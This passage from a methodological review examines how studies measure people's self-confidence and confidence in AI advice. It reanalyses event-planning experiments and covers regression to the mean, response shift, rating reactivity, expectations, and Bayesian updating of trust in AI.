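| Confidence in the AI | Random advice | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The slopes differ significantly in every row (p between 0.002 and 0.042). The researchers interpret the flatter slope as the larger increase. On this reading, declining advice boosted self-confidence when people had a choice, and receiving advice boosted it when they had no choice. Advice boosted confidence in the AI in both experiments.

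But a flatter slope need not mean a higher average. Suppose three people rate themselves 2, 4 and 6 before a task. Their ratings afterwards could turn out in any of these ways:

| What happens to the ratings | Started at 2 | Started at 4 | Started at 6 | Average after | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ratings move towards the middle | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
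| Ratings move closer together and drop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Everyone gains a point | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

When the ratings move towards the middle, the slope halves to 0.5 but the average stays at 4. The slope is also 0.5 when the average falls to 3. When everyone gains a point, which is a real boost, the slope does not change.

So people can keep the same rank order while their average rises or falls. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders* distinguishes the stability of people's relative positions from the stability of their average.

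Standardising the earlier and later ratings separately, as Colombatto and colleagues appear to have done, hides any general rise because it gives each set an average of zero. If everyone's rating went up by a full point, the standardised averages would stay the same. Moeller (2015), in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*, advises against standardising repeated measurements and quotes a warning that it removes information about changes in the average.

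According to the paper's discussion, both ratings increased markedly after the task. That may be right, but it can't be concluded from the slopes, and the text gives no average ratings on the original seven-point scale. Anyone could calculate these averages from the public data.

Ratings also tend to move towards the middle without any AI advice. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that the change in a score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively. If the ratings are equally spread out before and after, this correlation is:

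correlation between change and starting rating = −√((1 − r) / 2)

Here r is the correlation between the earlier and later ratings. If r is 0.68, the result is −0.40. People whose earlier rating was unusually low or high tend to move closer to the average, partly because such a rating often reflects a passing mood.

This happens with or without advice, so it doesn't explain why the slopes differ between randomly assigned groups. For ratings of the AI, the slopes could differ simply because everyone in the advice group had read the same text. Beforehand, each person rated their own idea of what an AI system would produce. Afterwards, they all rated the same few paragraphs, so it makes sense that their opinions drew closer together.

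### Comparing people who started out equally confident

The same regressions can also compare people who gave equal ratings beforehand. For self-confidence in the random-advice experiment, the fitted equation is approximately:

later rating = constant + 0.79 × earlier rating + advice × (0 − 0.11 × earlier rating)

Both ratings are standard scores, and "advice" is 1 for people who received it and 0 for people who did not. The part in brackets is the difference associated with advice. It is zero for someone who started with average self-confidence, +0.11 for someone who started one standard deviation lower and −0.11 for someone who started one standard deviation higher.

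The next table gives the results of this calculation for both ratings in both experiments. Each figure is the expected later rating with advice minus the expected later rating without it, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Experiment | Started 1 SD below average | Started at average | Started 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Optional advice | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Self-confidence | Random advice | +0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
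| Confidence in the AI | Optional advice | +0.61 | +0.44 | +0.27 |
| Confidence in the AI | Random advice | +0.38 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

The results support the researchers' conclusion for confidence in the AI. People who saw the advice rated the AI higher afterwards than people who did not, even when they were randomly assigned to see it or not. At an average starting rating, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.36. The fitted lines cross at a starting rating 1.7 standard deviations above average, so the difference is positive for most people.

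The people without advice rated output they had only imagined, so the experiment shows the effect of seeing this particular advice compared with imagining it. The advice was detailed and its gaps were easy to miss. Worse advice might have lowered the ratings.

Before seeing any output, people rely mainly on their general opinion of AI. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) found in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* that people who believed an algorithm was more accurate saw the same decisions as more confident. People also saw AI systems as more confident than humans who behaved identically, though the difference shrank as they watched more decisions.

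Random advice made no difference to self-confidence on average (p = 0.999). In a later analysis that combined the two experiments, later self-confidence averaged 0.00 both for people who received random advice and for people who didn't, each with a standard error of 0.05, so an average increase or decrease of more than about 0.14 standard deviations is unlikely. These results don't support the researchers' claim that receiving advice "causally boosts" people's confidence in themselves, if that claim is about the average person.

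Advice may still have raised self-confidence among people who started out unsure of themselves and lowered it among people who started out sure. But the evidence for this difference in slopes is weak (p = 0.042), and the researchers had looked at the results from 200 people before adding 100 more. They had openly planned to do this, but looking twice still makes a chance finding more likely than an ordinary p-value suggests.

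Within the advice group, people whose plans were closer to the advice were somewhat more confident in themselves afterwards than others who had started with the same rating. The expected difference between similarities of 0 and 1 was 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers conclude that seeing the advice, more than relying on it, drove the increases in confidence. For average self-confidence, though, only reliance was related to higher ratings. Since people chose how much to copy, this relationship could also arise because those who were pleased with their plans had kept more of the advice.

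Advice might raise average self-confidence in other tasks. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that compared people with and without AI help on questions the model usually got wrong. People admitted not knowing the answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Almost anyone can think of some steps for a dinner party, so advice had much less chance to make the planners overlook what they didn't know.

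### Why the self-confidence results differed

When advice was optional, people who declined it were more confident in their planning afterwards than people who asked for it, after adjusting for their earlier ratings. In the combined analysis, only the people who declined stood out, with an average of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with −0.02 for people who asked and 0.00 for both groups in the random-advice experiment.

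Colombatto and colleagues suggest two reasons. Writing a plan without help may have shown people that they could do it. Or they may have rated themselves higher to justify turning down the advice.

Random assignment to work alone did not raise self-confidence compared with receiving advice, though it should have if the explanation were simply that people discovered they could manage alone. The people without advice in the second experiment also wrote their plans unaided, but they had no decision to justify because they had not turned down any advice.

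The researchers say the justification account also fits their finding that changes in confidence did not carry over to later events. But they tested carry-over only in the random-advice experiment, where nobody could decline advice. To find out whether the higher ratings last, they would need to check how people in the first experiment who declined advice on one event rated their confidence on the next.

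A third possibility is that declining had no effect on confidence. The people who declined were more confident planners to begin with, and a single rating from 1 to 7 is only a rough measure of confidence. Suppose a woman and a man both rate themselves 5 before planning the dinner party. She usually gives herself a 6 and declines the advice, while he usually gives himself a 4 and asks for it. If their next ratings move back towards their usual levels, hers will be higher than his, and declining the advice will seem to have raised her confidence.

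Random assignment prevents this, because people who usually rate themselves at 6 are equally likely to end up in either group. The difference of 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment disappeared in the second, as this explanation predicts. The justification account predicts the same result, so the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The estimate for people who declined is less certain than the sample size suggests, because it is based on only about 150 of the 795 plans, which came from at most 74 people.

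The researchers propose that people who received advice at random took credit for knowledge they got from somewhere else, an error called misattribution. Studies of web search have found that looking things up makes people feel more knowledgeable. The researchers also cite *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), in which people who relied on AI help with logic problems became overconfident about their own performance. Misattribution could explain why people who relied more on the advice rated themselves slightly higher. But if it were common among the planners, their average self-confidence should have been higher with advice than without, and it wasn't. The planners' higher ratings of the AI suggest that they gave it much of the credit.

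Colombatto and colleagues also compared people in the first experiment who had asked for advice. Later self-confidence depended less on the earlier rating for people who used the least advice (slope of 0.48) than for people who copied the most (slope of 0.79). The researchers conclude that ignoring the advice boosted self-confidence. At an average starting rating, however, later self-confidence did not differ reliably between people who copied more and people who copied less (p = 0.743), so this too may be a change in spread without a rise in the average.

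### Ratings of the next event

Everyone in the random-advice experiment planned the first and last of the four events alone, so the researchers could check whether advice on the middle two affected the ratings people gave before the last one. They found no clear effect. Self-confidence fell slightly over the session, by the same amount in both groups.

That is unsurprising for self-confidence, because advice had not changed its average, so there was no effect to carry over. The result for confidence in the AI is less certain. Its change between the first and fourth events did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.068), but a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

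Fleming and colleagues' model of how people learn from their own ratings suggests that the advice would change people's expectations only slightly. In their dot-counting experiment, expectations moved about 23% of the way towards each new retrospective rating, so after two ratings they would move about 41% of the way (1 − 0.77²). If people updated their opinion of an AI system at the same rate, an advice effect of 0.24 standard deviations on the later ratings would leave a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations in expectations before the fourth event. Colombatto and colleagues could not reliably detect a difference that small with 300 people. The true rate for AI advice could be quite different.

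The events also varied. Someone who has just seen good advice about an office open house may not see it as strong evidence of how well an AI system would plan a camping trip. The researchers suggest that people may return to their general beliefs when the next task looks different, and that two rounds of advice may be too few to change those beliefs. An experiment with a longer series of similar tasks could test both ideas.

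### Completeness and missing steps

The researchers had GPT-4 score each plan's completeness by comparing it with an ideal response of, for example, 20 steps. GPT-4 rated how closely the plan matched each step, from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (very similar), or 0 if the step was missing, and counted the steps that scored above 3. This count measures how much of the list a plan covers, not how well the event would go. The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each plan explicitly mentioned the deleted steps.

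| Measure | Experiment | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ideal response covered | Optional advice | 55.0% | 27.4% |
| Share of the ideal response covered | Random advice | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Plans that included the one deleted step | Optional advice | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Share of the three deleted steps included | Random advice | 17.9% | 24.7% |

Randomly assigned advice made plans 12 percentage points more complete. When people chose whether to get advice, the gap between those who asked and those who declined was 28 points, mainly because those who declined wrote much sparser plans than people who had no advice available. Those who declined had been more confident in their planning than those who asked, but they may have wanted to finish quickly or thought a short plan was enough.

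Advice also made people less likely to include the steps it left out, by about seven percentage points when the researchers assigned it at random. Colombatto and colleagues call including a deleted step "response verification" and conclude that people did not check the advice thoroughly. Many probably didn't, but people who had no advice also left out about three quarters of these steps. Some of the omissions therefore occurred because people forgot a step or thought it unnecessary, such as music at a dinner party. Only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the advice. A long list may look finished, so people stop thinking of things to add.

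The researchers also tested whether people who were more confident beforehand wrote more complete plans. When advice was optional, self-confidence one standard deviation higher was associated with plans that were 2.0 percentage points less complete among people who asked for advice (95% interval 0.4 to 3.5) and 2.1 points more complete among people who declined it. The plans of those who asked may have been less complete because more confident people copied slightly less of a very detailed answer.

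The researchers take this to mean that people who worked alone had some insight into their performance and that AI advice disrupted it. But the interval for people who declined advice runs from 1.8 points less complete to 6.0 points more complete, so they may have had no insight. With random advice, more self-confident people wrote plans that were about three points more complete, and this relationship did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.154). They also included more of the deleted steps, which had not been the case when advice was optional. Confidence in the AI was not reliably related to completeness or to the deleted steps in either experiment.

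The researchers acknowledge that four plans per person are too few to measure sensitivity properly. These results therefore mix differences between people with differences within a person.

In the random-advice experiment, the researchers also checked whether ratings given after a plan reflected how complete it was. After controlling for the earlier rating and the advice, they found that people with more complete plans were not reliably more confident in themselves (p = 0.129) but were slightly more confident in the AI (p = 0.046). Nobody had told participants how complete their plans were or that the advice had gaps, and someone who pastes in a camping plan may not notice that it leaves out food until they are on the trip.

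## How do wording and timing change what a rating measures?

Colombatto and colleagues asked people about one event at a time, used a scale from 1 to 7, and told those who had not seen the AI's advice to imagine that they had. Other researchers ask about AI in general, use percentages, or don't ask non-users about the AI. These choices can change a rating even when the task and the AI system stay the same.

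### One task, a kind of task or AI in general

The broader a confidence question is, the less a single task should change the answer. A person can rate how well an AI system will plan Saturday's dinner party, how well it plans parties or how good AI systems are in general. If the dinner plan turns out badly, that is strong evidence on the first question, some evidence on the second and very little on the third.

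Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, collected narrow and broad ratings from the same 418 UK adults. XAI, or explainable AI, gives people some information about how it reached its output. Each person looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. Before the first case and after the last, they also filled in a 30-question scale of trust in the system as a whole.

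The researchers assembled five sets of 15 cases, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings for the cases, but only 0.2% of the variation in final trust in the system. Average trust in the system was 3.93 out of 5 before the cases and 3.89 after. If the researchers had asked only about trust in the system, they would have seen almost no sign that the set mattered.

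People hardly distinguished between the three questions about each case. Their answers correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, and the researchers merged the two questions about trust. More concrete questions might work better, such as how likely the AI's verdict is to be right and whether the person would skip a doctor's appointment because of it.

The questions before and after a task should have the same target. A researcher who also wants to know how opinions of AI in general change can ask about them at the start and end of the session. Confidence ratings for a kind of task, such as planning parties, are useful when people will soon do similar tasks.

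### Percentages, scores and seven-point scales

A researcher can calculate overconfidence only if expected and actual success are in the same unit. In *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2024) asked schoolchildren in China to rate their confidence in test answers from 1 to 7 and to predict their final exam marks out of 100. A child who predicts 85 and gets 75 has overestimated her mark by ten points. The researcher can't do this subtraction with only an average confidence rating of 5 out of 7.

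Converting a child's confidence rating of 5 on a 1-to-7 scale into a percentage does not settle whether she is overconfident, because the result depends on the method. Five out of seven is 71%, but 5 is also four of the six steps from 1 to 7, or 67%. If she gets 69% of her answers right, she is overconfident by the first method and underconfident by the second, and she may not have had any percentage in mind when she chose the rating.

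Ventura and colleagues made a similar conversion when they rescaled their trust questionnaire to run from 0 to 1 and compared the average after the task, 0.73, with measures of the AI's performance such as its accuracy. But a score of 0.73 only shows that participants leaned towards trusting the system. They may have expected it to be right much more or much less than 73% of the time. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy, which averaged 72%, are better suited to this comparison.

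A seven-point scale is enough to measure sensitivity, or whether people feel surer of their better work, because AUROC2 depends only on the order of the ratings. Measuring whether people are too sure requires percentages or expected scores.

Open-ended work makes this harder, because a plan is not simply right or wrong and the researcher has to define success first. The researcher could ask people how many of the 20 steps on an expert's list their event plan will include, and afterwards how many it did include, instead of asking how confident they are in planning an event. For a contract summary, the researcher could ask for the chance that a lawyer will find no errors. Someone then has to count the steps or check the summary, which takes far more work than collecting a number from 1 to 7.

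### People who did not use the AI

In the event-planning experiments, the follow-up question about the quality of the AI's advice was in the past tense, but people who had not seen the advice could only forecast its quality again.

People can make sensible forecasts about work they never do if they have done similar work before. In *Confidence Predictions Affect Performance Confidence and Neural Preparation in Perceptual Decision Making*, Boldt, Schiffer and colleagues (2019) had 16 people judge whether sets of coloured shapes were more red or more blue on average. A symbol appeared before each set, and most symbols indicated how difficult the set would be. On some trials the shapes never appeared, and people rated how well they thought they would have done. They gave higher ratings after symbols for easy trials than after those for hard ones, so they had learned what to expect. But about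 a third of the people in the first event-planning experiment had never used generative AI, so they had no such experience to draw on.

Averaging forecasts with ratings based on experience can understate a change in users' ratings. Suppose 100 people rate an AI system 5 before a task. The 60 who use it are disappointed and lower their rating to 4, while the 40 who don't use it stay at 5. The overall average falls by 0.6 points, to 4.4, although users' ratings fell by a full point.

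The simplest solution is to record who saw the AI's output and who used it, and to report their ratings separately. Non-users can still rate their own ability, since they did the task. If the researcher also needs their opinion of the AI, the researcher can show them its output after they hand in their own work. They could then judge the output, but they still wouldn't know how easy the AI is to work with.

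Usability ratings collected by different methods are also hard to compare, as *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability* notes. The paper compares ratings from an ordinary laboratory test with ratings that people give after a delay, from a video or from inspecting a product in advance. Equal averages don't guarantee that two sets of ratings measure the same thing. Thielsch et al. found nearly the same average before and after people used the websites, but the two ratings were only weakly related.

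### Re-rating one's earlier ability

Response shift can hide an improvement if people's standards rise along with their ability. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, points out that this can make even a randomised experiment give wrong results. A course can raise the standards of the people who take it but not those of the control group, so the two groups rate themselves on different scales.

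Howard recommends a retrospective pretest. After the course, people rate themselves as they are now, then as they were before it. Since they make both ratings at the same time, they presumably use the same standard. A retrospective pretest is different from rating how a task went after finishing it, and from trying to remember a rating given earlier.

Suppose a woman rates her event planning at 5 out of 7, then plans events with an AI system for a month. She comes to see problems in her old plans, and her new plans avoid them. She rates herself at 5 again. When a researcher asks how good she was a month ago, she answers 3. The change in her ratings then has two parts:

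after − before = (after − re-rated before) + (re-rated before − before)

5 − 5 = (5 − 3) + (3 − 5)

The first part is a two-point gain, and the second is a two-point response shift in the opposite direction. A researcher who had only the two ratings of 5 would conclude that she had not improved.

*A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes the five studies behind the method, which Howard and colleagues published in 1979. The first evaluated an Air Force communication skills course that aimed to make people less dogmatic. Participants' ratings suggested they had become more dogmatic, but in interviews they explained that the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they were to begin with. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with two groups. The group that gave ordinary ratings before and after the course reported no change, while 71% of the group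 that re-rated their earlier selves reported becoming less dogmatic.

Those people may have been repeating what the course had promised, so the researchers also compared ratings with behaviour. In one study, they randomly assigned women to a control group or to training in skills such as assertiveness, and scored their responses to eight recorded situations before and after. Ordinary ratings showed a training effect in 4 of 12 analyses, and re-ratings showed one in 8. Gains calculated from the re-ratings also matched the changes in the women's responses more closely. In another study, students interviewed volunteer clients before and after a semester-long course in helping skills. Judges' scores and the students' re-ratings both showed an improvement, but the students' ordinary ratings did not.

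When people re-rate their earlier skills, they may misremember how good they were, or give a lower rating because they want to have improved. The students on the helping-skills course recalled their original ratings almost exactly and still re-rated their earlier skills differently, so forgetting does not explain the difference, but wanting to have improved might.

*An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* (Nakonezny and Rodgers, 2005) tested this method on 240 students in Texas. A class of 124 had lectures on the epidemiology of infectious diseases, and a class of 116 took a different course. About half of each class rated their knowledge of the subject from 0 to 5 at the start of the semester. Near the end, everyone used the same scale to rate their current knowledge and then how much they had known at the start.

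Students who had the lectures re-rated their earlier knowledge 0.16 points lower than they had at first, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had no lectures lowered their rating by 0.30 points, which is unlikely to be chance. If the lectures had raised students' standards, the class that heard them should have shown the larger drop. Something else probably caused much of the drop, which would have looked like response shift without the second class for comparison.

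In the class with lectures, gains calculated from re-ratings still correlated somewhat more strongly with gains on a ten-question test than gains calculated from the original ratings did. But the correlation was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The researchers also suggest that labeling every point on the scale in words helped keep response shift small. A study of event planning could do the same by defining a 5 as, say, being able to plan a party for 50 people without help.

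In research on AI, re-rating suits self-confidence better than confidence in the AI. A person's ability may have changed since the first rating, but the system is usually the same one. If someone's rating of it drops from 5 to 3, they have learned something about it, changed their standard or answered carelessly. Re-rating could still show that the first rating had little basis. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) cite work that uses the method to detect other biases in first ratings, including biases from limited experience and from how people want to present themselves.

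A researcher who uses re-ratings should also keep the original ratings and ask a comparison group both questions. Testing people's unaided work before and after would show whether the gain is real.

### Effects of asking

A first rating can also pull the second towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Fleming and colleagues left out the affected ratings, but a researcher who wants to measure each person's change needs both. To check for anchoring, the researcher could ask a random half of the participants for only the later rating. If the average later rating is similar in both halves, the first rating probably had little effect on it.

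Nakonezny and Rodgers's study included groups of this kind. Among students who attended the lectures, final ratings averaged 2.34 and 2.21 in the two groups that had also rated their knowledge at the start, and 2.81 and 2.43 in the two that had not. These averages are imprecise because each group had only about 31 students, but they fit the idea that giving a low first rating led students to give a lower second one.

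Giving a rating may change how well people do the task, an effect called reactivity. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, review the evidence, including their own earlier experiments with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Students who rated their confidence after every problem scored higher than students who did not. Among older adults, giving ratings improved the performance of people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened the performance of people who were not. Double and Birney tentatively suggest that being asked for a rating reminds people of what they already believe about their abilities.

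*Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) tested whether the word "confident" is enough to cause this by giving people 12 of these problems online. Everyone first predicted their score, then gave one of the following ratings after each problem.

| Experiment | Rating after each problem | People | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | How confident they were in their answer | 34 | 7.06 |
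| First | How confident they were that two squares had the same colour | 34 | 7.18 |
| First | To what extent two squares had the same colour | 34 | 6.88 |
| Second | How confident they were in their answer | 40 | 5.98 |
| Second | How likely their answer was to be right | 42 | 6.52 |
| Second | To what extent two squares had the same colour | 39 | 6.33 |

Average scores did not differ reliably in either experiment, but the effect of the question depended on how well people had expected to do. In the first experiment, people who expected to do well scored higher if they rated their confidence in their answers than if they judged how closely the squares matched. People who rated their confidence about the squares showed a similar pattern, even though the squares were unrelated to the problems. In the second experiment, people who expected to do badly scored lower if they rated their confidence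 in their answers.

This evidence is fairly weak. These patterns had p-values between 0.029 and 0.048, and the effect appeared mainly among confident people in one experiment and unconfident people in the other. The researchers also excluded 64 of 287 participants for getting two or fewer problems right, which could distort the comparison if the ratings affected who scored that low.

Double and Birney suggest asking people how likely an answer is to be right instead of how confident they are, because scores did not depend reliably on people's predictions with the likelihood wording. But the difference between the two wordings was not reliable either (p = 0.236). The likelihood wording may also make ratings less informative, since likelihood ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with whether the answers were right, compared with 0.68 for confidence ratings.

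Stronger evidence supports having people finish answering before they give a rating. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, briefly showed students two squares of dots and asked which contained more. In one experiment, the 38 students analysed were right 79.2% of the time when they gave no rating and 79.8% when they rated their confidence after answering. They were right only 71.3% of the time when they gave the answer and the rating together, by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right".

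Ratings given before an answer can also affect performance. *Do Prospective Confidence Ratings Enhance Problem-Solving?* (Double and Birney, 2023) reports two experiments in which judging in advance whether a problem was solvable changed people's performance, regardless of how capable they thought they were.

Rating their confidence made no difference to children's performance in an ordinary school. Zheng and colleagues followed 795 children for three years, starting in fourth grade. In 6 of their 18 classes, chosen at random, the children rated their confidence after every question in their Chinese and mathematics tests. Over five rounds of tests, the average mark in Chinese was 62.7 with ratings and 62.0 without, and in mathematics it was 44.1 with ratings and 45.0 without. The data were about nine times more likely if the ratings had no effect than if they had one, and this result did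 not depend on the children's self-confidence.

Ratings given during a task may still affect what people say at the end. In another experiment by Double and Birney, people predicted their score on a reasoning test and estimated it again afterwards. Those who also rated their confidence after every problem gave final estimates that were less accurate and more closely related to their original predictions. Frequent ratings might therefore make people's estimates before and after a task agree more, while making the later ones less accurate.

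The effect may also depend on whether people are judging taste or fact. In three experiments, *Rating our certainty* found that asking people how confident they were made their ratings of likeability and agreement more extreme, but their estimates of age slightly less extreme. By analogy, asking about confidence might strengthen people's opinions of an AI system's writing style but not of its factual accuracy.

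None of these experiments involved AI. In the event-planning study, everyone rated themselves and the AI before planning and before choosing whether to see the advice. Answering those questions may have prompted some people to think harder about whether they needed help. Adding a group that gave no ratings until the end would test this.

### Effects of expectations

People can form an expectation about a task without being asked to rate it, and that expectation can affect their confidence afterwards. In a second experiment, with 18 people, Boldt and colleagues swapped the symbols for easy and hard judgements after four of the six rounds, so that hard judgements now followed the symbol for easy ones. People became more confident about the hard judgements, even though they had not written down a prediction first and their accuracy did not change reliably. Confidence in easy judgements that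 followed the symbol for hard ones did not reliably drop.

Expectations can also come from other people's opinions. Raita and Oulasvirta found that favourable reviews of a phone raised the usability ratings people gave it after using it. *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), a news article about their research, reports that users forgive usability problems in a device they expected to be good.

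High expectations can also lower a rating if the system disappoints. In two experiments in *An exploration of the relation between expectations and user experience*, people read a review of a simple online game, played it and rated it. Their ratings tended to move towards their expectations when the game was as they had expected, and away from them when it was not. Someone who has heard that an AI system drafts contracts like a senior lawyer might overlook one clumsy clause, but rate a bad contract lower than someone who had expected little.

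A researcher's introduction to an AI system can create such expectations. At a minimum, a researcher can give everyone the same neutral introduction. Ventura and colleagues went further and randomly gave people one of five introductions to the skin-lesion system. One had no examples, one showed two confident predictions, one showed two unconfident predictions, and two showed one of each. One of those last two also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could sharply change the AI's output.

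Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no reliable difference. But people who saw the demonstration with altered images gave reliably different trust ratings for the cases than people who saw no examples. On the broad trust scale, the differences between introductions disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. But the set of cases explained only slightly more of the variation in trust ratings than the introduction did (6.4% and 5.4%). When the researchers analysed how far the ratings were from the AI's actual performance, the set explained 30.6% of the variation and the introduction 3.2%. That performance, however, depended on the set. If everyone gave a rating of 70, people who saw a set on which the AI was 70% accurate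 would be exactly right, and people who saw a set on which it was 50% accurate would be 20 points off, even if nobody had noticed any difference between good and bad predictions.

People also never learned which predictions were correct, so they could judge the AI's performance only from the images, scores and maps. The researchers expected ratings to come closer to the AI's performance over the 15 cases. They found no evidence of this, but the statistical models they used to test it produced no reliable results, so the question remains open.

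Usability testers can measure people's expectations instead of trying to remove them. *Is this what you expected?*, a 2003 conference paper by Albert and Dixon, deals with pairing a rating of how difficult people expect a task to be with a rating of how difficult they found it. Suppose people expect to give an AI system 6 out of 7 for ease of use when summarising an email and 3 when redrafting a contract. Afterwards, they give it 3 for both. The later ratings alone make the two tasks look equally difficult, but comparing them with the earlier ratings shows that the email was harder than people expected and the contract was about as hard as they expected.

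## Do ratings predict whether people use the AI on the next task?

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray published a study in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave parts of the work to automatic controllers. People tended to hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in running the plant manually, and to keep control otherwise. Many later studies of AI start from this comparison.

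The article has the same title as a dissertation that Lee wrote under Moray's supervision. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments in which operators rated their trust and self-confidence while they worked with the plant. The first showed that a fault affected trust over several trials, not just the next one. The second compared the ratings with how much operators used each of three automatic controllers. Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. A simplified model of this kind would be:

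use of automation = φ × previous use + A × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

Here φ is the strength of habit, A is the effect of the gap between the two ratings, and the personal bias is an operator's general preference for automatic or manual control.

Lee's model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the controllers. It also described what operators did in the third experiment, which had different faults, and the operators' personal biases matched their general attitudes to automation. The ratings alone probably explained less of the variation, because the percentages are for the whole model and an operator who always leaves one controller on automatic is easy to predict without any ratings.

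Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also found that the more people's trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automation, both in a warehouse management task and in one where they looked for hostile ships. But in the first ship experiment, people gave their ratings only at the end. They may have rated the automation highly because they had used it a lot, so those ratings can't show what would have predicted their choices.

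### Thirty decisions with one AI assistant

People may use the same AI assistant to correct an essay and then plan a holiday. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens to people's ratings when they move between such tasks. The 240 US participants each made ten decisions on each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks was random.

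The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The grammar task was to judge whether a sentence was correct, so random guessing would have been more accurate than the AI.

On every trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one. Part of their pay depended on how well they did.

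Before each task and again after every trial, people rated their self-confidence and their confidence in the AI from 0 to 100. They gave their confidence in the AI as the chance that it would be right on the next trial. Even after a trial, people rated what they expected next rather than how the last trial had gone, though by then they had seen the AI work.

### How much one outcome should change a rating

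Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's ratings of the AI with a rule from Bayesian statistics, which describes how a consistent person would learn from evidence:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (prior weight + trials seen)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number of trials seen includes the latest one. The prior weight is how many trials of experience the person's starting belief counts for.

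Suppose a woman starts a task believing that the AI has a 70% chance of being right, with a prior weight of 9. This means she holds the belief as firmly as if she had already watched the AI nine times and seen it succeed 70% of the time. If the AI then makes an error, her rating should change under the rule by (0 − 0.70) / (9 + 1) = −0.07, a drop of seven percentage points to 63%. If the AI is right instead, her rating should rise by three points to 73%.

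People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayesian updating implies. The slope between the actual changes and the Bayesian ones was 0.52, so someone like her would drop by three or four points, to about 66%.

To find each person's prior weight, the researchers asked two more questions before every task. If the AI's next answer were correct, what would the person think of its chances on the trial after that? And what if it were incorrect? Under the rule, the gap between the two answers determines the weight:

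prior weight = 1 / (belief after a success − belief after an error) − 1

The woman would answer 73% and 63%. The gap is 0.10, which gives 1 / 0.10 − 1 = 9.

The study therefore compares how much people's opinions changed with how much they said an error or a success would change them. This is fairer than assuming one prior weight for everybody, but many people gave answers that made no sense under the rule, such as a higher rating after an error than after a success. Only 3,430 changes passed the strictest checks. With looser checks, or an assumed weight where the answers were unusable, the slope was 0.47 to 0.49. People may also exaggerate how much an imagined error would sway them, which would make their actual changes look too small.

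### Ratings that did not move

In August 2026, the same researchers published a reanalysis of these data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju). It found that 67.3% of people's ratings of the AI did not change after a trial, and another 9% changed by less than five points.

Different individual responses can produce an average of about half the Bayesian change. Suppose ten people rate the AI at 70%, all with a prior weight of 9, and then see it make an error. Bayesian updating would lower each rating by seven points. The average drop is half that if everyone lowers their rating by 3.5 points, or if five people lower theirs by seven points and the other five leave theirs unchanged.

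The data look more like the second case. Among the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.95, compared with 0.49 overall. Ratings were also more likely to change when the outcome was surprising, such as an error by an AI the person had rated at 90%. This helps explain how a third of the ratings could produce about half of the change the rule requires.

Leaving out the ratings that didn't change removes every case in which someone should have changed their rating and didn't, so the slope was likely to rise whatever people were thinking. The resulting slope of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention, and the researchers treat it as a description of the data.

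An unchanged rating doesn't prove an unchanged opinion. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten may think slightly less of the AI after an error and still enter 70. Others may have repeated their earlier rating because they were tired of a question they had already answered twenty times. The data can't distinguish these people from those who learned nothing.

Some people never changed their rating of the AI within any of the three tasks. Their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at the end of a task, as far off as at the start. For everyone else, the gap shrank from about 31 points to 21. The people who never changed their ratings had seen equally surprising outcomes, and in the wider analysis neither AI literacy nor self-confidence reliably predicted who would leave their rating unchanged throughout a task.

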